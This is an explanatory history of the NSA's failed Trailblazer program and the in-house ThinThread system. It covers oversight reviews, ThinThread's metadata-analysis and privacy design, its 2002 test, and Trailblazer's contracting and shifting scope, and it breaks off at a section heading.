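# The NSA's Trailblazer Program: Its Failure, Its Rival ThinThread, and Intelligence Computing Built in Secret

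## The NSA's data problem in the late 1990s and the bodies that oversaw it

Trailblazer was the US National Security Agency's main attempt to build a system that could find useful intelligence in internet and mobile-phone traffic. Outside companies did most of the work, which began in 2000. The NSA abandoned the program in 2006 after spending, by most accounts, more than a billion dollars. During those years it also dropped ThinThread, a much smaller system its own staff had built for the same job.

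The NSA is a Defense Department agency that President Truman created in 1952 with a secret memorandum. Its main work is signals intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and it also protects the government's own communications. Listening stations around the world, most of them run by the armed services, collect the signals and send them to headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Staff there decrypt and analyze what they can and pass the results to the White House, military commanders and other intelligence agencies. In its briefing book for the incoming administration, the NSA (2000) attributed about 60 percent of the President's Daily Briefing, the summary the president gets each morning, to signals intelligence.

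### From telephone circuits to packets

For most of its history the NSA listened to analog signals moving between two fixed points. A traditional telephone call held one circuit open between two phones for as long as the call lasted, so anyone who intercepted that circuit could hear the whole conversation in order. Much of this traffic traveled by radio, microwave relay or satellite, where antennas could pick it up. The volume grew every year, but slowly enough for the agency to keep up.

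On the internet, a sender's computer splits a message into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and the network routes each packet separately. The packets of a single email may take different paths, mixed with packets from millions of other people, so an eavesdropper on one link may catch only part of the message. The eavesdropper then has to pick out the right packets, put them back in order and work out whether they hold an email, a phone call or a picture before anyone can judge whether the message was worth collecting. The NSA called this work digital network exploitation.

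The volume of communications was also growing quickly. Lieutenant General Michael Hayden of the Air Force, the NSA's director from 1999, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2002) that during the 1990s the number of mobile phones in the world rose from 16 million to 741 million and the number of internet users from about 4 million to 361 million. Packet traffic overtook traditional traffic in the same decade. He said the agency was still producing good intelligence, but from a shrinking share of what it could have been collecting.

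The NSA also faced a growing number of formats. It had developed as a set of largely independent divisions, and the House intelligence committee complained in 2000 that this structure no longer matched how communications worked. Radio, satellite, microwave, cellular and cable networks now connected to one another, and every new kind of traffic appeared on all of them. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, quoted the complaint in *The National Security Agency* (2001) and described two further problems. Strong encryption, which only governments used to have, had become cheap or free. Telephone companies were also replacing microwave links with fiber-optic cable, which carries signals as pulses of light inside glass. Satellites cannot pick up those signals, so intercepting them requires physical access to the cable.

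James Bamford, who had written a book on the NSA, told the Los Angeles Times that the agency was exaggerating the fiber problem to mislead adversaries and win sympathy in Congress, as Drogin reported in *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (2000). Bamford pointed out that North Korea, Kosovo and Somalia had little fiber. His argument was reasonable for those places but weaker for al-Qaeda, which, as Hayden argued, could use the communications system that the world's telephone industry had already built.

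The distinction between metadata and content matters for everything the NSA tried next. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when, how often and for how long, while content is what they said or wrote. Encrypting an email hides its content but leaves some metadata readable, because the network still needs an address to deliver it to. The Congressional Research Service noted that the NSA sometimes had to rely on such traffic patterns when it could not break a code. Metadata also takes up far less space than content, and a computer can search it for links between people without anyone listening to a call.

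### The agency Hayden took over

Hayden became director in the spring of 1999 (in March according to the Congressional Research Service, in May according to Drogin). Over the previous decade the NSA had lost about a third of both its staff and its budget. It had shrunk mainly by not hiring, which was humane and easy but left it short of people who understood the new networks. Replacing old systems meant taking money from operations that still produced intelligence. Hayden tried to shift about $200 million a year this way, but by his account the executive branch and Congress approved only a third of that.

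In 1997 the Senate intelligence committee set up a panel of scientists, which reported that the NSA had systematically postponed modernizing its infrastructure in favor of meeting daily demands for intelligence. In 1998 the House intelligence committee called for "very large changes" in the agency's culture and methods, ordered outside management reviews and put conditions on parts of its budget.

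Hayden commissioned two reviews in his first months. A group of NSA employees spent sixty days on one of them. Their *New Enterprise Team (NETeam) Recommendations* (1999) described a leadership crisis that had lasted most of a decade and an agency with no overall strategy. The report called systems development "out of control" and said that different offices built overlapping systems because nobody had the job of comparing them. Many of these in-house projects were built without a stated requirement, and managers could not readily tell Congress what things cost. The team wanted one small, powerful office to control all the money for modernizing signals intelligence.

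Five outside experts delivered their own review three weeks later, on October 22, 1999, and the NSA (2000) released it the following year as the *External Team Report*. They wrote that secrecy was critical to the mission but could also breed insularity. Most employees came straight from college and stayed for their whole careers. Staff knew that the agency was falling behind on the new networks, but the culture discouraged them from reporting bad news to their superiors, and those who spoke frankly to the reviewers didn't want anyone to know. Managers had acted on almost none of the many good studies of the NSA from the previous ten years.

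The outside reviewers also found that when managers compared building a system with buying one, they counted the cost of components but treated labor, utilities and floor space as free, which biased the comparison toward building. The reviewers wanted the NSA to buy much more from industry. They also warned Hayden that the agency was short of the skills needed for large purchases and would have to develop a cadre of professional program managers who could deliver systems on time and within budget.

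These documents are harsh, partly because Hayden had asked for shortcomings. The employees' team said it had left out the agency's considerable virtues for that reason. Still, the insiders and outsiders worked separately and reached much the same conclusions. Most senior staff told the outsiders that budget cuts had caused the trouble. All five outsiders disagreed and thought the management problems would be just as bad if Congress restored every dollar.

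On the evening of January 24, 2000, a software fault brought down the network at Fort Meade. It stayed down for between three and four days; NSA documents differ on the exact length. Hayden told his staff in *Message from the Director re: Major Systems Failure* (2000) that the agency was still collecting data and storing it, but it could not process what came in. In its press statement, the agency put the recovery cost at $1.5 million and said it was confident that no significant intelligence had been lost. According to the classified NSA briefing book written that December, the outage had greatly reduced the intelligence available to decision makers, and the President's Daily Briefing had shrunk to a small portion of its usual size. Both accounts can be true, because the agency worked through the backlog afterward, but intelligence that arrives several days late may be useless.

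George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked people from industry to review the outage independently. Their conclusions appear in the NSA's *Steering Committee Final Report*, written in 2000 and declassified in 2012 with much of the technical detail blacked out. The reviewers concluded that poor management had caused the outage. Several officials had overlapping authority over the network and often worked at cross-purposes, and the reviewers saw little sign that anyone was accountable for it. They also noticed a habit of blaming every problem on a lack of resources. The outage should have surprised nobody, because the network's own technicians and the agency's inspector general had already identified most of the weaknesses behind it. Porter Goss, the Florida Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, had made the same complaint within weeks of the failure. He told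 the Baltimore Sun that this was ordinary commercial equipment and that people had seen the trouble coming (SunSpot, 2000).

### How the Pentagon buys a large system

Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, its big projects fall under the department's purchasing rules. These rules divide a purchase into stages so that officials can stop a bad project before it becomes expensive.

Buying a system starts with requirements, a statement of what users need it to do. Planners are then supposed to compare several ways of meeting them. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 requires agencies to weigh competing investments in information technology by their expected return, adjusted for risk. The NSA's purchasing circular, issued in January 2001, told managers to look for existing technology that might do the job and to watch for duplicated effort.

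If the job goes to industry, the government picks a prime contractor, the company responsible for delivering the whole system and managing the other companies that work on it. The contractor usually has to show that the main functions work before anyone builds the full version. Trailblazer's trial version was called the technology demonstration platform. Hayden later described the intended sequence in his memoir, in a passage quoted by a critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The program would define the concept, build the demonstration platform to show some early capability and reduce technical risk, begin limited production, and then deploy the system in phases.

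After the trial, a program needs a Pentagon approval called Milestone B to move from technology development to full system development. An official called the milestone decision authority grants or refuses it. The largest costs normally come after this approval, so this is the natural time to ask whether the trial worked and whether something cheaper would do. To answer, the official depends on accurate and complete information. The official can mistakenly approve a program, even on schedule, if managers have left a rival system out of the comparison or described the trial too favorably.

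Trailblazer started in fiscal year 2000, and its first operating version was due in fiscal 2009, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The plan was to deliver it in "spirals," rounds of development that each add something to the last. Even so, nine years was a long time given how much the internet had changed in the 1990s.

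### Who could check the NSA

An inspector general is an official inside a department or agency who audits it and investigates complaints. The NSA had its own, who worked for the director. The Defense Department had another, outside the NSA's chain of command, with a telephone hotline for reports of fraud and waste. The 2004 audit of Trailblazer and ThinThread began with a complaint to that hotline. Inspectors general can demand documents, interview staff and make recommendations, but they cannot cancel a program or make managers fix one. A correct warning from an inspector general had not prevented the January outage.

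Congress had stronger tools, since its intelligence committees and defense appropriations subcommittees could cut the NSA's money or attach conditions to it. The Senate and House had each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s, after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. The law required the NSA's director to keep the committees "fully and currently informed." In 2000 the agency sent 71 formal notifications, in addition to the roughly 30 replies a year it gave to questions and instructions from Congress. Lawmakers could also call on their audit office, the Government Accountability Office, though its auditors had far less access to intelligence agencies than to the rest of the government.

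All of this oversight came from people with security clearances. Most organizations also face public scrutiny from journalists, outside engineers, competitors and voters, but the NSA faced very little. The Congressional Research Service described the two intelligence committees as essentially surrogates for the public, because so much of the material was too sensitive to show to anyone else.

The outage illustrates the difference. Hayden told his staff that the failure was an operational secret, and he spoke to key members of the congressional committees that same week. The public learned of it on Saturday, January 29, when ABC News broke the story. By then the network was running again. An official briefed on the crisis asked Drogin whether he knew of any modern company that went off-line for four days. A telephone company with such an outage would have heard from its customers within minutes,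 and competitors would have been contacting those customers by the afternoon.

The NSA was less secretive than it had once been because, with the Cold War over, it had to justify its budget in public. Hayden gave interviews and released the two 1999 reviews, by then a year old, after a trade publication requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency was less open about money than about management. In December 2000 Trailblazer was first on the NSA's list of signals intelligence projects that needed more funding than the budget provided, but the declassified copy of that list does not give the amount.

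## ThinThread: a small system built by NSA staff

By December 2000, when Trailblazer headed that list, ThinThread was already working on live traffic. A small group of NSA employees had installed a prototype in November, after about four years of work on it and an earlier system.

### The builders and the cost

Ed Loomis, who designed computer systems for the NSA, led the early work. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), his team began in 1996 with a prototype called GrandMaster, which was followed by ThinThread. GrandMaster had to take in huge numbers of internet packets, join them into readable messages, pick out the most interesting ones without human help, and delete or encrypt everything else.

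William Binney, an analyst who had become a senior technical official, wanted to automate much of what analysts did by hand. He built ThinThread's back end, which analyzed the collected traffic, checked whether it involved Americans and passed on anything of foreign intelligence value. Kirk Wiebe, a senior analyst, tried to win over the rest of the agency.

The three worked through a small group called the Signals Intelligence Automation Research Center. They had a working prototype by 1999, according to Patrick Eddington's *Did Hayden's Flawed Decisions make America More Vulnerable?* (2017). Eddington, a former CIA analyst, sued the Defense Department for records of the dispute while he worked at the Cato Institute. His lawsuit forced the release of passages that the government had blacked out of the department's 2004 audit. He is firmly on the builders' side, so his account needs some care.

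Eddington puts ThinThread's cost at about $3 million, but he uses the figure differently in two articles. *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (2017) gives it as the cost of the prototype. His later article says that Diane Roark, a Republican on the staff of the House intelligence committee, steered that amount to the project after the prototype had impressed her, which would make the total higher. Neither article makes clear whether the figure covers salaries, which NSA managers tended to leave out of in-house costs. Even at several times $3 million, ThinThread would have cost a small fraction of what Trailblazer did.

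### How the system worked

The NSA has never published a full technical description of ThinThread. Most public knowledge of the design comes from its builders and from anonymous officials who spoke to the Baltimore Sun. *NSA rejected system that sifted phone data legally* (Gorman, 2006) described a pilot program from the late 1990s that could analyze huge amounts of communications data without breaking privacy laws. Gorman's sources listed four tools: a sorter for phone and email data, a tool that encrypted Americans' identities, a monitor that tracked how analysts used the data, and software that mapped who was in contact with whom. The political blog Daily Kos reprinted part of the list.

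ThinThread sorted messages as they went past, close to the point where the NSA intercepted them. It kept the few that looked useful and let the rest go. Its builders thought the agency's trouble came from storing everything for analysts to search later. Binney told The Intercept that analysts who receive everything "can't see the threat coming."

The system then used metadata to build a contact graph, a diagram in which each phone number or email address is a point and a line joins any two that have been in contact. An analyst can start from a known suspect and follow the lines to previously unknown people.

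Some of those people would be US persons, a legal category that covers citizens and permanent residents. US law restricts what the NSA may do with their communications. ThinThread encrypted their phone numbers and other identifying details, so analysts saw a code instead. An analyst could ask for decryption only after finding evidence of a threat, and the builders intended the person's identity to stay hidden until a court approved the request.

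The monitoring tool logged what analysts did with the records. It was meant to catch misuse, but it also looked for the search methods that worked best. Some analysts suspected that managers would use it to judge their performance, and the NSA later dropped it.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the NSA is watching an arms dealer, A, who lives abroad. Over one month the system picks up these calls:

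| Caller | Person called | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 |
| A | F | 2 |
| B | C | 3 |
| B | D | 4 |
| B | F | 1 |
| C | E | 3 |

B, C and D also live abroad. E is an American in Ohio. F answers the phone for a taxi company in A's city and takes calls from 300 other customers.

The software starts from A's number. It keeps the records of A's calls, calls by A's contacts and calls by their contacts, and ignores unrelated traffic. If it only counted steps, every taxi customer would be as close to A as C and D are, at two steps. The software therefore has to detect that F's number connects otherwise unrelated people and exclude it, or the analyst gets 300 false leads. With F excluded, B is one step from A, C and D are two steps away, and E is three.

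Because E's number has an Ohio area code, the software encrypts it before an analyst sees the graph. In its place, the software always shows the same label, such as US-417. The analyst can therefore see that C called US-417 three times, always within ten minutes of hearing from B, but not whose phone it is. The system reveals the number only if this pattern and the other evidence about B and C persuade a court. The log records every search, so an analyst who looked up a former girlfriend's number would leave a trace.

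Real traffic is harder because an email address has no area code. Software has to infer from other clues whether the address belongs to an American, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Encryption hides E's identity from the analyst, but one can still object that the government holds a record of her calls.

### Cancellation in August 2001

NSA lawyers made that objection before the September 11 attacks. Hayden writes in his memoir, in a passage Eddington quotes, that the lawyers told ThinThread's advocates that no system could legally do what theirs would do with American data. Collecting metadata broadly meant including calls between foreigners and Americans, whatever the software did with them afterward. Hayden also writes that he argued for a limited use of ThinThread in 2000, when he feared another attempt like the failed millennium bombings, and that the Justice Department turned him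 down.

Eddington disputes this, saying that ThinThread scanned traffic, set aside and encrypted the suspicious part that involved Americans, and let the rest pass. He adds that what the NSA's legal office told the Defense Department's auditors contradicts the memoir. An intelligence official told the Sun that the NSA could have run ThinThread legitimately even in peacetime. No court ever ruled on the question. The disagreement was partly about when collection takes place. The builders relied on analysts being unable to read a person's identity without permission, while Hayden's advisers worried about gathering the data at all.

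People gave other reasons for the cancellation besides the law. Hayden also believed that ThinThread could not handle enough traffic, and he preferred to bring in industry. Roark kept pressing the NSA to make ThinThread fully operational, and Hayden resented what he saw as technicians lobbying a congressional staff member to overturn decisions they had lost inside the agency. In April 2000 he sent the workforce a message that Eddington reads as a warning against taking such arguments to Congress. One official blamed the decision on "turf protection and empire building," in a passage of the Sun's story that Daily Kos quoted.

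Maureen Baginski, one of Hayden's subordinates, formally ended ThinThread's development about three weeks before the attacks, according to Eddington, but Gorman wrote that the NSA shelved the project after the attacks. NSA testers were still evaluating it in March 2002.

Baginski probably ruled out ThinThread as the agency's main system but left what already existed in place. A prototype was still running at a pilot site. By Loomis's account, within days of the attacks managers ordered parts of ThinThread into what became Stellar Wind, a warrantless surveillance program, but left out the privacy software. According to Daily Kos, two intelligence officials told the Sun that the agency considered encryption unnecessary once President Bush had authorized the program. The three builders retired at the end of October 2001, and Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, took charge of what remained.

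Congress had also directed the NSA to deploy ThinThread at several collection sites. According to Eddington, the 2004 auditors found that Hayden had delayed the deployment. Plans to deploy the system therefore continued after the decision to stop developing it, and someone had to determine whether it was ready.

### The test of March 2002

An NSA test and evaluation team did preliminary research in February 2002, carried out the formal evaluation from March 1 to March 18, and dated its assessment March 25. The Department of Defense Inspector General reproduced the team's seven findings in an appendix to the 2004 audit, with many passages blacked out, and described the work as a pre-deployment assessment.

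The best-known finding is also the most favorable. The testers wrote that there were "no technical issues that would prevent THINTHREAD," and the next words are censored. The missing words may just be "from being deployed," or they may name a particular place or set of conditions, because the testers refer later in the same appendix to deployment "to" a censored destination. The finding is evidence that the software worked well enough to install somewhere, but weaker evidence that the NSA could have run it everywhere. The testers also judged the development procedures effective, said that cooperation with the pilot site was going smoothly and made no recommendations on this point.

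The censor removed nearly all of the second finding. It concerned risks, since the testers referred readers to their other recommendations "to address these risks." In one legible line, the testers note that people who needed some ThinThread files to correct faults could not open them.

The testers called three of the remaining findings serious risks to successful deployment. One was the lack of documentation. ThinThread had no user manual, which made mistakes and calls for help more likely. The team had not finished instructions for installing or maintaining the system, but was writing some with the pilot site. The program also had no written goals, no program plan and only an outline schedule. The testers thought that a single team handling both development and deployment could overcome these gaps, but they still wanted the documents written and said that writing them would require more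 people.

Planning for deployment was also behind. The team had concentrated on demonstrating the prototype at one site and had not worked out who would install and operate the system elsewhere, what authority those people would have, or which other parts of the NSA needed to be involved. In March 2002 it was still defining the extra jobs.

Staffing was the third serious risk. ThinThread had too few people with the skills to plan and carry out installations, and too little help-desk and maintenance support. The three leading builders had retired four months earlier, which must have made this worse, but their departure does not explain why a system with a working prototype in 1999 still had no user manual in 2002. In the 1999 review, employees had complained that NSA offices built systems without stated requirements, and ThinThread was one such system.

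The testers treated the last two groups of problems as less urgent. User support was informal, with no contact list and no system for tracking reported faults, so a person who ran into trouble had to know somebody on the team. Some interviewees found the team unresponsive, while others got prompt corrections. One employee handled certain requests alone, by phone and email. This was workable for a few users, but the testers expected it to become difficult as the number grew.

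ThinThread also had no configuration management, a controlled record of which version of the software was in use and what had changed. The testers wrote that without this record, going back to an earlier version after a bad upgrade would be extremely risky. The software could detect its own faults, but they remained until an operator fixed them by restarting a process or replacing hardware.

More fundamentally, the team had no clear specification and no method for validating ThinThread's results. The testers concluded that no one could tell whether the system had succeeded or failed. They still wrote that neither this problem nor the weak user support would have prevented successful deployment, and that their recommendations on these issues were meant to make ThinThread more efficient once deployed.

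The test results were mixed. Supporters can point out that there were no known technical obstacles, and management could have supplied manuals, schedules and additional staff for little money by the NSA's standards. But the system still faced three serious deployment risks and was not quite finished. The 2004 auditors went further than the testers, calling ThinThread "less costly and more capable" than Trailblazer and "ready for deployment," in a passage that Eddington published from the less censored copy. That is a fair reading of the test for the software at the pilot site, but the NSA did not yet have the organization needed to support it across the agency.

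### The dispute over scale

Hayden's main technical objection was that ThinThread could not grow. He wrote in his memoir that his best technical people found parts of it elegant but told him that "it just wouldn't scale." The Intercept reported that he told the PBS program Frontline it was no answer to the "volume, variety and velocity of modern communications." He was more generous in a 2016 radio interview with Hugh Hewitt, saying that ThinThread was good and that the NSA had taken "a whole bunch of elements" from it for its eventual solution, but that the whole system could not cope with the volume of modern traffic.

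The builders reply that Hayden had the problem backward. A system that keeps everything has to grow with the world's communications, whereas ThinThread kept only what mattered. A digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits a second for each speaker, so storing both sides of a five-minute call takes nearly 5 megabytes. The call's metadata might take 100 bytes, about 50,000 times less.

Discarding most of the traffic addresses the storage problem well but the speed problem only partly, because the software still has to inspect the traffic first, as fast as the cable or satellite link delivers it. No public document gives the measurements needed to tell whether ThinThread's front end could keep up with the NSA's busiest links.

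Sources disagree about which kinds of communications ThinThread handled. The Intercept described it as a system for internet communications and Trailblazer as a larger effort to gather all kinds. Gorman's sources said that ThinThread sorted both phone and email data. If The Intercept's description is right, the NSA needed more than ThinThread, but it could still have used ThinThread for internet traffic and bought other equipment for the rest.

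Hayden's most specific evidence comes from a trial at Yakima in Washington State, where the NSA intercepted foreign satellite signals. In the account Eddington quotes, Hayden says that training the system on one target, out of potentially thousands, took several months. He says it then did little better than a person would have, produced too many false positives and needed a lot of human help. At three months per target, a single team would have needed 250 years to train it on a thousand targets. Later targets might have gone faster, though, and Hayden does not say how many people did the training or how they scored the results.

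An analyst who used the prototype after November 2000 told the auditors that ThinThread gave him intelligence he had not been able to get before. His account and Hayden's could both be accurate, since a tool can produce many false leads and still find something valuable. Neither is a controlled comparison, which would require analysts to work through the same traffic with and without ThinThread and count the useful discoveries and false alarms.

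According to Eddington, the auditors considered the scaling objection and rejected it. Their view deserves some weight because they had access to classified studies and interviewed staff. The March 2002 test provides less evidence about scaling. In the parts that survive, the testers worried about growth mainly because there were too few people to support additional users, which is a different problem from software that cannot process the traffic.

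The NSA's later use of ThinThread is stronger evidence that the design could scale, at least in one part. The contact-mapping component became Mainway, the system the NSA used to analyze Americans' phone records after the attacks. In 2006 the Sun's sources, as quoted by Daily Kos, called this component the backbone of the agency's warrantless surveillance. They also said it was the only component the agency had adopted, and considered the result far less capable than ThinThread as a whole. Mainway shows that contact mapping could work beyond a small pilot, but not that the front end, the encryption and the monitoring could have as well. This history is consistent with both Hayden's statement that the NSA reused pieces of ThinThread and the builders' complaint that it threw away the most valuable ones.

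Some anonymous officials told Mark Hosenball of Newsweek in 2010 that ThinThread, like Trailblazer, was a "wasteful failure." Daily Kos quoted an anonymous intelligence official who had told the Sun in 2006 that several independent studies, as well as the pilot tests, found ThinThread's filtering and privacy protection superior and credited it with discovering important new targets. This favorable account is more specific, and the published parts of the 2004 audit partly support it. The officials' claim of failure came without figures or a named test. It also fits poorly with the NSA's comments on the audit, in which managers asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to emphasize that the agency valued the ThinThread capability, although they were answering severe criticism and had reason to sound appreciative.

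Hayden's doubts about running the whole system across the NSA were reasonable, but the public evidence does not show that they were correct. A trial at several busy sites, with agreed measures of success, would have largely settled whether he was right, for a small fraction of Trailblazer's cost.

### The September 11 claim

The builders and Roark have argued for years that ThinThread could have prevented the September 11 attacks if the NSA had fully deployed it by early 2001. This counterfactual depends mainly on the choices Hayden and the government's lawyers made in 2000. Baginski's order of August 2001 matters little to it, because three more weeks of development would not have been enough to deploy ThinThread across the agency.

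The most direct evidence came from Drake, who said in the documentary *A Good American* that the NSA ran ThinThread after the attacks on data it already held. By his account, as Eddington relates it, the software found signs of al-Qaeda's plans that other systems and analysts had missed, along with parts of the plot that had failed. Drake said that managers then ordered the study suppressed. The study has not become public, so outsiders cannot check what the software found or how many false leads it produced.

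If Drake's account is accurate, the NSA already had useful information and failed to recognize it. This supports the builders on an important point, because ThinThread was supposed to correct that failure. But finding the relevant contacts was much easier after the attacks, when investigators knew the hijackers' names and could tell which contacts mattered. In the summer of 2001, an analyst would have had to pick the same contacts out from many others without knowing what kind of attack to expect. A fair test would have used only what the NSA knew at the time and counted every alarm that ThinThread raised.

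Hayden's side can cite the false positives at Yakima and the legal advice. The legal objection is serious because the hijackers were in the United States during the final months before the attacks, and the lawyers had said ThinThread could not handle communications with people inside the country. The slow training is a weaker objection here than in the argument over scale, because al-Qaeda was one target and the NSA could have put it first.

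Stopping the plot would have taken more than a correct alarm. ThinThread would have had to be running where the plotters' communications passed, and an analyst would have had to believe the result. The NSA would then have had to send it to an agency that could make arrests, in time and with enough detail to act on. Drake's test bears on whether the software could have found the clues, but not on what people would have done with them.

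According to Eddington, the two official inquiries into the attacks, by Congress and the 9/11 Commission, did not examine the claim. He wrote in one article that ThinThread could have prevented the attacks, and in the other that it could have helped prevent them. The evidence supports the possibility that it could have helped, but falls far short of establishing that it could have prevented the attacks.

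## Trailblazer: a large system bought from contractors

ThinThread's team was so small that one employee handled some users' requests by phone. Trailblazer was a much bigger project from the start. More than 130 potential partners attended the NSA's open day for contractors in August 2000.

*System error* (Gorman, 2006) traced the program to November 1999, when Hayden made it a centerpiece of his "100 Days of Change" for the agency. He signed its charter on March 24, 2000. The charter is not public, but the Department of Defense Inspector General summarized it in the 2004 audit. Trailblazer had to create a new signals intelligence enterprise that could exploit the "global network," meaning the world's connected phone and computer systems. Its managers had to turn the NSA's requirements for digital network exploitation into a technical design and then build it. They also had to change how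 the agency dealt with the people who used its intelligence and begin retooling the NSA "programmatically, technologically, and culturally."

The search for contractors took seven to eight months. Seven teams, made up of more than 100 defense companies, internet start-ups, universities and other organizations, submitted proposals in January 2001. On March 29 the NSA hired Booz Allen & Hamilton, Lockheed Martin and TRW to carry out concept studies. According to the NSA's *National Security Agency Awards Concept Studies for TRAILBLAZER* (2001), the studies would define the system's architecture, its cost and how to buy it. Hayden had therefore committed the agency to changing its culture through this program a year before anyone had worked out what the program would build. The auditors also date the effort to demonstrate Trailblazer's essential capabilities from March 2001.

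At that point the NSA expected to decide in 2002 whether to begin limited production, but that year it ordered a trial version, the technology demonstration platform. On September 18 it gave the job to a team led by Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a San Diego company that did about two-thirds of its business with the federal government. A month later SAIC announced that the contract was worth an estimated $280 million over 26 months, according to Washington Technology's *SAIC team gets demonstration phase of Trailblazer* (2002). SAIC's partners included Boeing, Computer Sciences Corporation and Booz Allen, which had led one of the concept studies.

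An NSA spokesperson quoted in Nextgov's *NSA contract advances Trailblazer* (2002) called the award a significant shift from planning to development. The award came two and a half years after the charter.

### What the system had to do

Gorman interviewed 25 intelligence professionals for her article, 13 of whom had worked on Trailblazer or overseen it. Most spoke anonymously because the program was classified. One of them estimated that the NSA threw away 95 percent of what it gathered without converting it into readable form. The agency decided what to keep largely by where a message came from and whether it contained certain keywords. It turned the remaining 5 percent into text or voice recordings and sent each item to only one division. A message sent to the Latin America division might never reach an analyst tracking a terrorist group financed by drug smuggling there.

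Under the original plan, Trailblazer would convert everything into text or voice. Software would then look for new patterns and for connections between people, store the results in one searchable database, and forward the most important items to the right analysts. Those analysts could then run their own searches, whichever division they worked in. If the 95 percent estimate was right, converting everything meant converting 20 times as much material as before, even if traffic stopped growing. ThinThread's builders had instead chosen to discard most traffic as it went past.

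The NSA planned to assemble this system largely from commercial technology. In its announcement of the SAIC contract, the NSA (2002) said the team would integrate commercial products already "proven to be scalable, agile, robust, secure, and interoperable." This approach was attractive because companies had spent heavily on databases and search software, and an agency that bought their products could also buy the upgrades.

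However, products from different companies do not automatically work together. If one database stores a London phone number with its country code and another stores it without, software comparing the two will treat them as different phones and miss the connection. Someone has to choose one format and convert all the records to it, then do the same for names, dates, email addresses and everything else an analyst might want to match.

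Intelligence officials told Gorman that the NSA never defined such a standard format for Trailblazer's data. But the agency's managers told the auditors that they had put considerable effort into an open and scalable architecture that followed Defense Department, commercial and NSA standards. These accounts may describe different things. Trailblazer needed engineers to agree both on how machines exchange data and on how to write a phone number, and it is possible to agree on the first without the second.

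The team was to use the demonstration platform to find such problems. In *TRAILBLAZER Announces Award of Technology Demonstration Platform (TDP) Contract*, Hayden (2002) told the workforce that the team would master the hardest technical and integration risks in a limited setting before scaling up to the whole mission. He listed four key risks: framework implementation (building a common base for the software), enterprise integration (connecting it to the rest of the agency), information assurance (keeping the data secure), and knowledge management and discovery (helping analysts find what they needed). Only knowledge management and discovery dealt directly with the problem that had led the NSA to start Trailblazer.

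### A goal too wide to measure

The first plan contained more than 1,000 priority items, and the list grew. Trailblazer began during a reorganization of the NSA, and two former officials told Gorman that managers rushed to have their projects redefined as part of it. The director favored Trailblazer, so a project inside it looked safe from budget cuts. Several parts of the agency ran the program in turn, including a Transformation Office that closed after a year, the Signals Intelligence Directorate and the Information Technology Directorate. Each new set of leaders changed the design. A congressional aide said the NSA changed its account of what Trailblazer was and would achieve every year or so.

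By 2004 the auditors were describing Trailblazer's scope as the information technology framework for "the entire [redacted]." Despite the redaction, it is clear that the program had moved some distance from finding useful intelligence in internet and phone traffic.

Nobody could easily tell how far along such a program was. Analysts can test a tool for finding suspicious messages by running it on old traffic, but progress through a list of 1,000 items is harder to judge. A team that has finished 700 may be most of the way there, or it may have nothing an analyst can use, because the other 300 include the connections between the parts. Cultural change is even harder to measure. Managers can count training courses and new procedures, but those counts don't show whether the culture has changed.

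The complaint that led to the audit alleged that the NSA had wasted a large sum, now censored, on Trailblazer. The agency's managers replied that the program was about cultural transformation, processes and policies as well as digital network exploitation. On that view, critics who looked only at the software left out part of what the money had bought.

The managers had a reasonable point about what the agency needed. Both 1999 reviews had blamed the NSA's troubles more on management than on technology, and new software alone would not have persuaded divisions to share their data. But Hayden could have pursued management reforms separately. Combining them with the software in one program left Congress and the Pentagon without a clear standard for deciding whether Trailblazer had failed.

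According to a former intelligence official, Hayden responded to the September 11 attacks by pushing for faster work, which left no time to review the program and correct early mistakes. A year later, he told staff in a message about the SAIC contract that he had ordered a rapid rollout of the demonstration platform, which fits this account.

### Why Hayden went to industry

Hayden gave his fullest public explanation on April 14, 2005, at his confirmation hearing for the country's second-ranking intelligence post. The transcript is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Lieutenant General Michael V. Hayden* (2006). Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked him when he had learned of Trailblazer's overruns and what he had done about them.

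Hayden answered that the NSA had been "America's information age organization during America's industrial age." It had once needed to build its own computer systems because nobody else could. By 2000 private companies had caught up, so he decided, with the support of both intelligence committees, that the agency should stop building its own. The five outside experts had also recommended this in 1999, although they had warned him that the NSA lacked people who could manage large purchases.

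He then told Wyden that "we overachieved." He meant that the agency had gone too far in its new approach of writing down requirements and expecting companies to deliver a finished product. He said companies did remarkably well when the agency asked for something they already sold, or something close to it, but were no better than the NSA at inventing something new. He now wanted a middle course between doing all the work in-house and "just exporting the problem."

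He had described something like that middle course in 2002, when he told staff in a message about the SAIC award that success would require "the continuous engagement of customers and developers" and that the contractors would work with almost every part of the agency. He later said that the NSA had not treated industry this way. The outside experts' warning may explain why. Working closely with a contractor takes many people who understand both the technology and the contract, and the agency had too few.

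Hayden's testimony also casts doubt on the plan to use commercial technology. He said that when he described the NSA's needs to several leaders of the computing industry, they whistled and told him the task was bigger than anything they did. If so, no product on the market could have been proven at the scale the NSA needed, whatever the agency's announcement said. Industry could supply storage, databases and networks, but someone would still have to invent the part that found the few important messages among the rest.

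The ThinThread group had been working on that part, and Hayden had rejected its system, the most promising in-house candidate, before he learned that contractors could not do any better. His experience suggests that the NSA should have bought ordinary equipment and kept the development of new technology close to its analysts. It does not mean that the agency should have built everything itself, since its employees' own 1999 review described in-house development as out of control.

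Hayden attributed 60 percent of Trailblazer's difficulty to "the raw difficulty of the challenge." Wyden interrupted to ask about the size of the overrun before Hayden got to the other 40 percent. The split was a rough judgment by the person responsible for the program, so it deserves limited weight. The challenge was certainly hard, but the NSA chose how much of it to attempt at once, and in that sense some of the 60 percent also resulted from a management decision.

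His last lesson was to give up "moon shots" in favor of incremental improvement and spiral development. Yet the Pentagon's auditors described Trailblazer as a series of spirals, and the plan that Hayden recalled in his memoir, *Playing to the Edge*, also proceeded in stages. The program was labeled incremental from early on, but it lacked a small first version that analysts could use within about a year and whose failures could change the plan for the next one.

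### William Black and SAIC

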